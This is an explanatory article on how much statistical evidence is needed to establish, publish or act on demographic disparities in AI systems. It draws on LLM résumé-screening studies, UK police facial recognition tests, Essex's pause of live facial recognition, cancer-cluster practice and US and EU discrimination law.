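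Tests of language models that screen résumés conflict even more clearly. *OpenAI's GPT Is a Recruiter's Dream Tool* (Yin, Alba and Nicoletti, Bloomberg, 2024) had GPT-3.5 rank eight equally qualified candidates 1,000 times for each of several jobs. If the model had no preference, each group would come first 12.5% of the time. For a financial analyst's job, names common among Asian women came first 17.2% of the time, and names common among Black men 7.6%. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. White-associated names had an advantage in 85% of the statistical tests and female-associated names in only 11%.

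Later tests of chatbots found a preference for women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomised names and details. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar white men, by amounts that would change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

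These studies mostly had enough data. By the usual formula, about 180 rankings would be enough to tell 17.2% from 7.6%, and Bloomberg had 1,000. They disagree because they asked different questions, and several features of the design matter:

- **The model.** Wilson and Caliskan's models compare texts for similarity, while chatbots have had further training that discourages prejudiced answers. Bloomberg tested a chatbot from an older generation than those in the 2025 studies.
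- **The task.** A model that must rank eight people has to put someone last, so a faint preference can decide the order. A model that scores one résumé at a time can give everybody the same mark.
- **The prompt.** Karvonen and Marks could remove the gaps with a simple instruction not to discriminate. The gaps came back when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of applicants.
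- **The names.** Wilson and Caliskan found that results also depended on how common a name is in written text and on the length of the résumé. A name therefore carries more than race and sex.
- **The order.** Rozado (2025), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two candidates. They chose the woman 57% of the time, but they chose whoever came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. A test that didn't shuffle the order could easily mistake the second effect for the first.

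Ranking the same eight résumés a thousand times shows very precisely how one model treats those résumés under one prompt, but it shows little about other résumés, models or prompts. An employer's own software, prompt and applicants could produce a gap in either direction. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the published figures are a poor guide to what applicants face now.

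### A disparity that police knew about

The British police face matcher is a different kind of failure, because the disparity remained despite good evidence. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test in which the laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies that supply actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody images. The right person was in the database for 3,513 searches and missing for another 3,914, where any candidate that scored above the threshold was a false positive.

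| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduced the ratio of the Black false positive rate to the white rate from more than 100 to about four, but increased the difference between them from 5 to 39 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found subjects who were in the database at different rates, 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

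Each volunteer supplied about ten of the searches that had no correct match, so the effective sample was smaller than the number of searches. For Asian subjects, the laboratory ran about 950 of these searches, but its standard error of 1.1 points is what about 320 independent searches would give. Even 320 is more than the 195 needed to detect a gap between 4.0% and 0.04%.

The laboratory made 12 main comparisons and said it didn't need to correct for multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values below about 0.004. The differences in false positives between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men would easily meet that threshold, but the overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025) and the difference between age groups (p = 0.005) would not.

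A false positive puts someone in the custody database at risk, rather than the person in the CCTV image, because the person in the database may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. Black women would account for about 1% of searches but 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, while White men would account for 69% of searches and 29% of the wrong candidates. The laboratory also warned that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

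The Home Office had draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September and ordered a higher match threshold. Liberty Investigates found that they reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that the share of searches with a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

In the laboratory, moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If the same was true of police photographs, most of the possible matches that disappeared at the higher threshold must have been wrong. Alternatively, blurred stills may score much lower than posed photographs, so that the higher threshold also discarded many correct matches. In that case, the laboratory's error rates don't describe real searches well either. Forces could have found out which explanation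 was right by checking a sample of the lost matches.

The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Liberty Investigates which threshold was in use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparity is large. The Home Office received the final test report in April 2025, and the public saw it in December. CaraComp reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. At that annual rate, police ran about 180,000 searches while the final report was unpublished. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the vendor had newer versions with smaller demographic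 gaps.

Police documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these facial recognition searches as of November 2025. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* later described one. Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles away, although he offered evidence that he had been in meetings in Southampton that day. The police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him.

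The government asked the police inspectorate to investigate whether the bias had affected people. The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors also found that officers had uploaded blurred images or images showing several faces, and had relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases. CaraComp reports that forces don't always log their searches. Without those logs, nobody can count how many people in each group became suspects because of a false match. The disparity in arrests therefore remains unknown nearly three years after the government commissioned the tests.

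The Home Office has bought replacement software that it says shows no significant demographic variation at some settings. As with live facial recognition in London, a setting that produces almost no false positives will show no significant variation even if the software is biased. In its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent body with powers to monitor police use and enforce standards.

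### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

The table sorts these cases by how they held up against later evidence. The required sample sizes assume 80% power, and the last numeric column gives the size of the smaller group.

| Case | Original gap | Needed per group | Available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Limits 10 and 20 times higher for husbands | – | A few couples | Dissolved |
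| Gender Shades (IBM) | 34.7% against 0.3% | 15 | 271 | Upheld, then narrowed |
| Hospital risk score | 26% more illness at the same score | – | 6,079 | Upheld |
| Rotterdam welfare model | Higher scores for women and parents | – | The model itself | Upheld, but found late |
| COMPAS | 45% against 23% | 75 | 1,488 | Gap upheld, measure disputed |
| Amsterdam welfare model | More wrongful flags for non-Dutch people | – | About 1,600 in the pilot, all groups | Reversed in the pilot |
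| Résumé screening (GPT-3.5) | 17.2% against 7.6% | 180 | 1,000 rankings | Direction disputed |
| Police face matcher | 4.0% against 0.04% | 195 | About 320 in effect | Upheld, but acted on late |

Of the eight AI findings, only the one about the Apple Card did not hold up, whereas 87% of the suspected cancer increases went unconfirmed. That doesn't make suspicions about AI more reliable than suspicions about cancer. Most of the AI cases were recorded because someone found a disparity in a large data set, while the cancer investigations began because residents were worried. The Apple Card case was the only one of the eight that began with public complaints. A fair comparison would need the outcome of every complaint about an AI system, including those that a regulator closed with a letter.

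The gaps are also unusually large. The COMPAS and *Gender Shades* investigations had nearly 20 times as much data as they needed to detect them, and Bloomberg had more than five times as much. If a lender approved 50% of one group and 45% of another, investigators would need 1,560 decisions per group to detect the gap reliably, and few newspapers would lead with a 5-point gap. For most investigators, it would be more useful to know how often findings of that size hold up, which these cases don't show.

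Each case also needed someone who could recheck the finding with better data. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer cooperated, *Gender Shades* tested software that anyone could query, and Florida's public-records law made the COMPAS scores available. Findings about systems without this kind of access tend to be neither confirmed nor refuted. Audits that found nothing mostly go unpublished, and so do disparities that an operator discovered and quietly fixed.

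Even a fair sample of eight findings would give only a rough estimate of how many fail to hold up. If one of the eight failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from 0.3% to 53%.

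## How much evidence is enough to publish, sue or halt a system?

How much evidence an action needs depends on how much harm would come from acting wrongly and from wrongly failing to act. New York's regulator opened its Apple Card inquiry on evidence from a few couples. British police kept using their face matcher for more than a year after a laboratory measured a hundredfold gap in false matches. The regulator had weaker evidence but an easier decision, because an unnecessary inquiry does little damage.

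### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let *p* be the probability that a disparity is real, given everything the investigator knows. Acting is a mistake if there is no disparity, and holding back is a mistake if there is one. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* times the cost of a miss is greater than 1 − *p* times the cost of a false alarm, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

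If acting on a false claim is as bad as failing to act on a true one, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the claim is true. American civil courts use roughly this threshold, since a claimant usually wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not.

Suppose 10,000 people a year apply to the lender, and 2,000 of them belong to group B. An unjustified 10-point gap would mean 200 more of those 2,000 are refused each year, and each might lose $2,000 by borrowing elsewhere on worse terms. Ignoring the gap for a year would cost them $400,000 in total. The other costs in this table are also illustrative.

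| Action | Cost if there is no disparity | Cost of not acting if there is one | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for records | $20,000 | $400,000 | 5% |
| Have staff review every refusal | $100,000 | $400,000 | 20% |
| Publish an accusation | $600,000 | $400,000 | 60% |
| Halt the system for a year | $3.6 million | $400,000 | 90% |

The $20,000 is staff time. A false accusation could drive customers away from a fair lender, and the newspaper might have to pay damages. Halting a fair system would deprive all 10,000 applicants of a source of credit, a loss of $360 each. Asking for records doesn't end a disparity by itself. If the records led to a remedy only half the time, the threshold for asking would rise from 5% to 9%.

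A p-value doesn't give *p*, so the investigator has to start with a guess at how often such suspicions are right and then update it. Goodman and colleagues found that investigators had confirmed 13% of suspected cancer increases. That is one possible starting point, although it isn't the true share of real clusters and nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. A 13% probability is odds of about 0.15 to 1. A significant result multiplies the odds by the power divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 16 for a test with 80% power at the 5% level. A non-significant result at that level multiplies them by the miss rate divided by 95%.

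| Evidence about a suspected 10-point gap | *p* | Strongest action justified |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | 13% | Ask for records |
| Not significant, 100 decisions per group | 10% | Ask for records |
| Not significant, 385 per group | 3% | None |
| Significant, 100 per group | 46% | Review refusals |
| Significant, 385 per group | 70% | Publish |
| Significant in two separate samples of 385 per group | 97% | Halt |

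The second row shows the lender's actual result, 50 approvals against 40 with 100 decisions per group. That result barely changes the probability, so the investigator still has good reason to ask for more records.

These answers depend on the assumed losses and the starting probability. If each wrongly refused applicant loses $10,000 instead of $2,000, the threshold for publishing falls from 60% to 23% and the threshold for halting from 90% to 64%. A lender that counted only its own losses might put the cost of missing a harm near zero and never act. If the starting probability were 5% instead of 13%, a significant result from 385 decisions per group would raise it to 46% instead of 70%. If investigators publish these assumptions, readers can substitute their own.

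### How the CDC raises the bar in stages

Health departments have long matched their effort to the evidence. They receive more than 1,000 reports of suspected cancer clusters a year, according to an American Cancer Society estimate that Foster and colleagues cite, and can't study them all. The CDC's current procedure starts with checks that take little effort and moves to more demanding ones only if there is reason to.

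In the first phase, staff fill in a standard form with the types of cancer, the number of cases, the patients' ages at diagnosis, the area, the period and any suspected exposure. They also ask how the caller learned of the cases, since callers rarely know about every case and may count cancers that spread from elsewhere in the body. Many inquiries end here, after staff give the caller information about the cancer and its known causes.

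In the second phase, staff work through ten criteria, which CDC's *Phased Approach to Respond to Community Inquiries* sets out. Six concern the cases:

- whether there are more than expected
- whether the difference is statistically significant
- whether the cases bunch in certain years or the rate has risen
- whether deaths are unusually high
- whether the cases are concentrated in one place
- whether the cancers share causes and are also elevated in neighbouring areas

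The other four concern the environment. Staff consider whether anyone has raised an environmental concern, whether people could plausibly have been exposed, whether research links the contaminant to the cancer, and whether the timing fits.

Staff assess the pattern further if there are more cases than expected and they answer yes to at least one of the other five questions about cases. If they answer yes to any environmental question, they also consider that concern, usually with another agency, even if cancer rates are normal. Statistical significance is one of the ten criteria, and the CDC guidance states that it "should not be the deciding factor".

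If the town with three expected leukaemia cases had six, the ratio of observed to expected cases would be 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 3.9 by Foster and colleagues' formula. The excess wouldn't be significant, but the town would still qualify for further assessment if four of the six diagnoses came in one year.

This threshold is easy to meet. A town with normal risk and three expected cases has a 35% chance of getting four or more, and with so few cases staff can easily find some bunching in time or place. The procedure therefore lets many false alarms through to the next step. That is sensible because the next step may only involve drawing a map or calling a colleague.

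The third phase begins with a feasibility assessment. Officials check whether the data exist, whether they have the staff and money for a study, and whether there are enough people to detect a meaningful difference. Foster and colleagues recommend using a power calculation to decide what kind of analysis, if any, is worth doing. If there are too few cases for a comparison, investigators can describe the patients in detail and look for something they have in common. If a full study is feasible, they write down the case definition and hypotheses before the analysis and share the protocol with a committee of residents. A study that follows exposed people forward in time could take 10 to 20 years or longer.

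If every answer in the second phase is no, the agency still writes to the person who raised the concern to explain what it checked, and it keeps the area under routine monitoring. Monitoring makes up for some of the low power of a single test, because cases accumulate. A regulator that receives complaints about the lender could likewise keep the file open and add each year's decisions to it.

### Do tests of chance belong in an investigation?

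Some epidemiologists would go further than the CDC. *Assessment of chance should be removed from protocols for investigating cancer clusters* (Coory and Jordan, 2013) recommends dropping p-values and confidence intervals from cluster investigations, mainly because they are impossible to interpret when nobody knows how many other groups could have raised the alarm. *The ABC breast cancer cluster* (Coory, 2010) calls these "silent" multiple comparisons, unlike those in a clinical trial, where researchers at least know how many subgroups they tested. In the Brisbane breast cancer case, the excess looked overwhelming or unremarkable depending on the assumed number of comparisons.

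Coory and Jordan would focus on finding out what people were exposed to, and would study the patients as a series of cases instead of comparing their number with registry rates. Past investigations give this some support. Coory and colleagues noted in 2009 that investigators who don't find a common cause early rarely find one later, whatever the statistical results.

But they also gave a reason to keep the test. When investigators can't find a cause, the public often wants to know whether the cluster could be due to chance, and an agency that refuses to answer may look evasive. Choosing the population after seeing the cases, which Rothman warned about, makes the p-value unreliable, as Coory and Jordan say, but it makes the raw count just as misleading. Without some allowance for chance, investigators would search for a poison in every town that had an unlucky run of cases.

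People who investigate AI systems can often avoid this dilemma by testing their suspicion on new decisions. Coory and Jordan's advice to look at exposure also applies, since investigators can examine which inputs a system uses while they wait for the sample to grow.

### What American courts have counted as a disparity

Someone who sues needs evidence that a court will accept, and American courts and agencies have used several tests that can give conflicting results. One of them, the four-fifths rule, does not account for sample size. If an employer's true selection rate is 50% for both groups and the investigator sees 100 decisions per group, the observed rates will fail the rule about 11% of the time. If the true rate is 10% for both groups, they will fail more than half the time.

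The Supreme Court used a different measure in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in a Texas county where 79% of residents were Mexican American. Over 11 years, the county called 870 people for jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court said a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that selection was random. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.05, and three to about 0.003.

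Later the same year, *Hazelwood School District v. United States* showed how much that test depends on the comparison group. A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. In the wider area, 15.4% of teachers were Black, which implies 62 Black hires and a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. Without the city of St. Louis, which had its own policy of recruiting Black teachers, the share was 5.7%, which implies 23 Black hires and a shortfall of less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back to settle which comparison was right.

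The standard-deviation test has the opposite weakness to the four-fifths rule, because any gap, however small, will exceed two standard deviations if the sample is large enough.

| Decisions per group | Selection rates | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations | Four-fifths rule | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 1.3 | Disparity | None |
| 1,000 | 2% and 1% | 0.50 | 1.8 | Disparity | None |
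| 1,000 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | 6.8 | Disparity | Disparity |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 2.8 | None | Disparity |

The 1978 federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule make exceptions to it. A gap too small to break the rule can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a gap that breaks the rule may not count if it rests on small numbers. Practical significance means that the gap is big enough to matter, but the guidelines don't say how big that is.

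In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance gave opposite results. The city's police department used a hair test for drugs, and officers who tested positive could lose their jobs. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers' results and 0.3% of white officers' results were positive. The ratio of their pass rates, 98.7% to 99.7%, was 0.99, which did not indicate a disparity under the four-fifths rule. But the gap was about seven standard deviations, and Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail. The appeals court held that a statistically significant gap was enough to show a disparity, and declined to require practical significance as well.

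The Boston case shows why investigators should report the rate of harm along with the pass rate. They can also avoid most of these disagreements by comparing a confidence interval with a tolerance they have chosen and defended, because the interval shows how large the gap might be and how much data the estimate is based on.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools every year and to post a summary of the results. The auditor divides the selection rate of each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two by the rate of the group selected most often, but the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

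Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. If a million people apply, the auditor can exclude a group of 19,000, which is large enough to reveal a gap of about 1 percentage point around a selection rate of 50%. If 200 people apply, the auditor must include a group of four, whose ratio is almost pure chance. A minimum number of people would work better, or a requirement to publish the smallest gap the data could reveal for each group.

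The studies of the law that Black and colleagues describe mainly examine whether employers comply and which weaknesses might explain its limited effect. In one of them, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.

### Who still enforces the law?

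US federal agencies have largely withdrawn from cases that rest on statistics alone. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close such complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its lending rule. The statutes remain in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private claimants can still sue under it.

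Job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability, and Cen and colleagues list the case as still under way in 2026. But private claimants have no examiners to send in, and they need evidence to obtain evidence. States have also acted. Chien and colleagues cite an Illinois law that protects employees from AI-related discrimination.

The EU's AI Act classes most software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Developers have to check their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions, which could remove the need to guess which group people belong to. Public bodies and lenders also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The Act sets no numerical limit on disparities.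 These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027. An investigator in late 2026 therefore can't assume that an operator already has the documentation.

British public bodies have had a related duty for longer. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law by using live facial recognition without ever taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The claimant didn't have to prove bias. Under this kind of duty, an outsider needs only enough evidence to show that the operator should have checked.

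### Essex pauses and resumes

Essex Police checked its facial recognition software for bias, then had to act on conflicting results. The force had at first relied on bias figures that its supplier, Corsight, attributed to the US standards institute, but Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the institute holds no information to support them. The Cambridge study then found that the software recognised Black volunteers more often than others. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Black people made up about one in four of the volunteers but four of the six whom the software misidentified. If each error were an independent draw, that would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and the study called it "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Essex Police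 still maintain that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications.

Essex Police last used the system on 26 August 2025, then paused it because of what the force called potential bias. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to an audit by the data protection regulator, but the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force stopped before the audit.

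The cameras had led to 120 arrests in about a year, so a seven-month pause meant forgoing roughly 70, minus any that officers made by other means. The pause probably prevented two or three recorded false alerts. On those figures alone, it looks hard to justify. But by continuing, the force would also have risked breaching its equality duty and losing public trust in a tool it planned to keep using. Pausing was also a crude remedy for the gap in correct identifications. It ended the unequal treatment of wanted people, but it did nothing to help find missing white children, whom the software was more likely to overlook.

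During the pause, Corsight revised its software and the force consulted its ethics committee and the chief scientific adviser to the police. The adviser recommended a match threshold between 50 and 55. Lowering it from 55 to 51 would have found 1.7% more wanted people but caused 0.23% more false alarms, which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile. The force stayed at 55, the threshold it had always used.

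The force also reviewed its past deployments and found no disparity in alerts, stops or arrests. That review couldn't test the finding that had caused the pause, because the force deletes unmatched faces within 0.4 seconds and so, as it told its Data Ethics Committee (2025), can't know whom the software missed. A second trial with volunteers could have tested that finding. According to the *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), published by ecda, the county's data analytics centre, the committee advised the force to bring the two research teams together to explain their different results, and to test the software regularly.

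Essex resumed in April 2026. By the end of July it had scanned 353,000 faces and received 173 alerts, none of them false, according to Corsight. Even if the software hadn't improved, there was a 58% chance of seeing no false alerts, based on the old rate of four in 2.6 million faces. Based on the old share of alerts that were false, the chance was 14%. A count of false alerts also gives no information about the people the cameras miss.

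The pause was a reasonable response to provisional evidence, but the reasons for ending it were weaker. The force relied on the National Physical Laboratory's finding of no significant gap, but that test dates from May 2025, so it probably describes the software before Corsight revised it. The force could have announced in August what result would bring the cameras back, such as evidence that the gap in correct identifications was under 5 percentage points. In the Cambridge trial, the software recognised about half the people it should have. At that rate, software with no true gap would need about 1,240 independent observations per group to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard, far more than 188 volunteers can supply.

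Jennings promises a quarterly review of outcomes by age, sex and ethnicity. In February 2026, a planned independent assessment of the system's fairness still had no date. The ICO wants every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from the watchlist.

### What to put in the report

Everyone who decides how to respond to a disparity should leave a record that others can check, including those who decide to do nothing. The CDC already expects health departments to explain how they investigated and what happens next, even when they find no excess cases. The table adapts that practice to AI systems.

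| | Asking for data | Publishing | Suing or halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | The cases that raised the suspicion, and how they came to light | Decisions per group, dates, source and missing records | The same for a second sample, with the version of the system |
| Denominator | What is unknown, and a request for it | People exposed in each group, and who never applied | Exposure confirmed from the operator's logs, if possible |
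| Minimum detectable disparity | The smallest gap the requested records could reveal | The same for every group tested, including those with no finding | The tolerated gap, and whether the whole confidence interval exceeds it |
| Comparisons made | How the investigator picked this group | Every group, outcome and cut-off tried | The comparisons fixed before the second sample |
| What would change the conclusion | The result that would close the inquiry | Records or explanations that would lead to a correction | The result that would end the case or restart the system |

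With only 100 decisions per group, the lender's investigator could fill in the first column in a few sentences. The system approved 50 of 100 sampled applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, so the true gap could be anything from 4 points in group B's favour to 24 points in group A's. A sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 20 points. After complaints from members of group B, the investigator compared only these two groups, and only their approval rates. The lender should therefore release 385 decisions per group, with incomes and debts. If those show no significant gap, the investigator will close the inquiry and publish that result as well.
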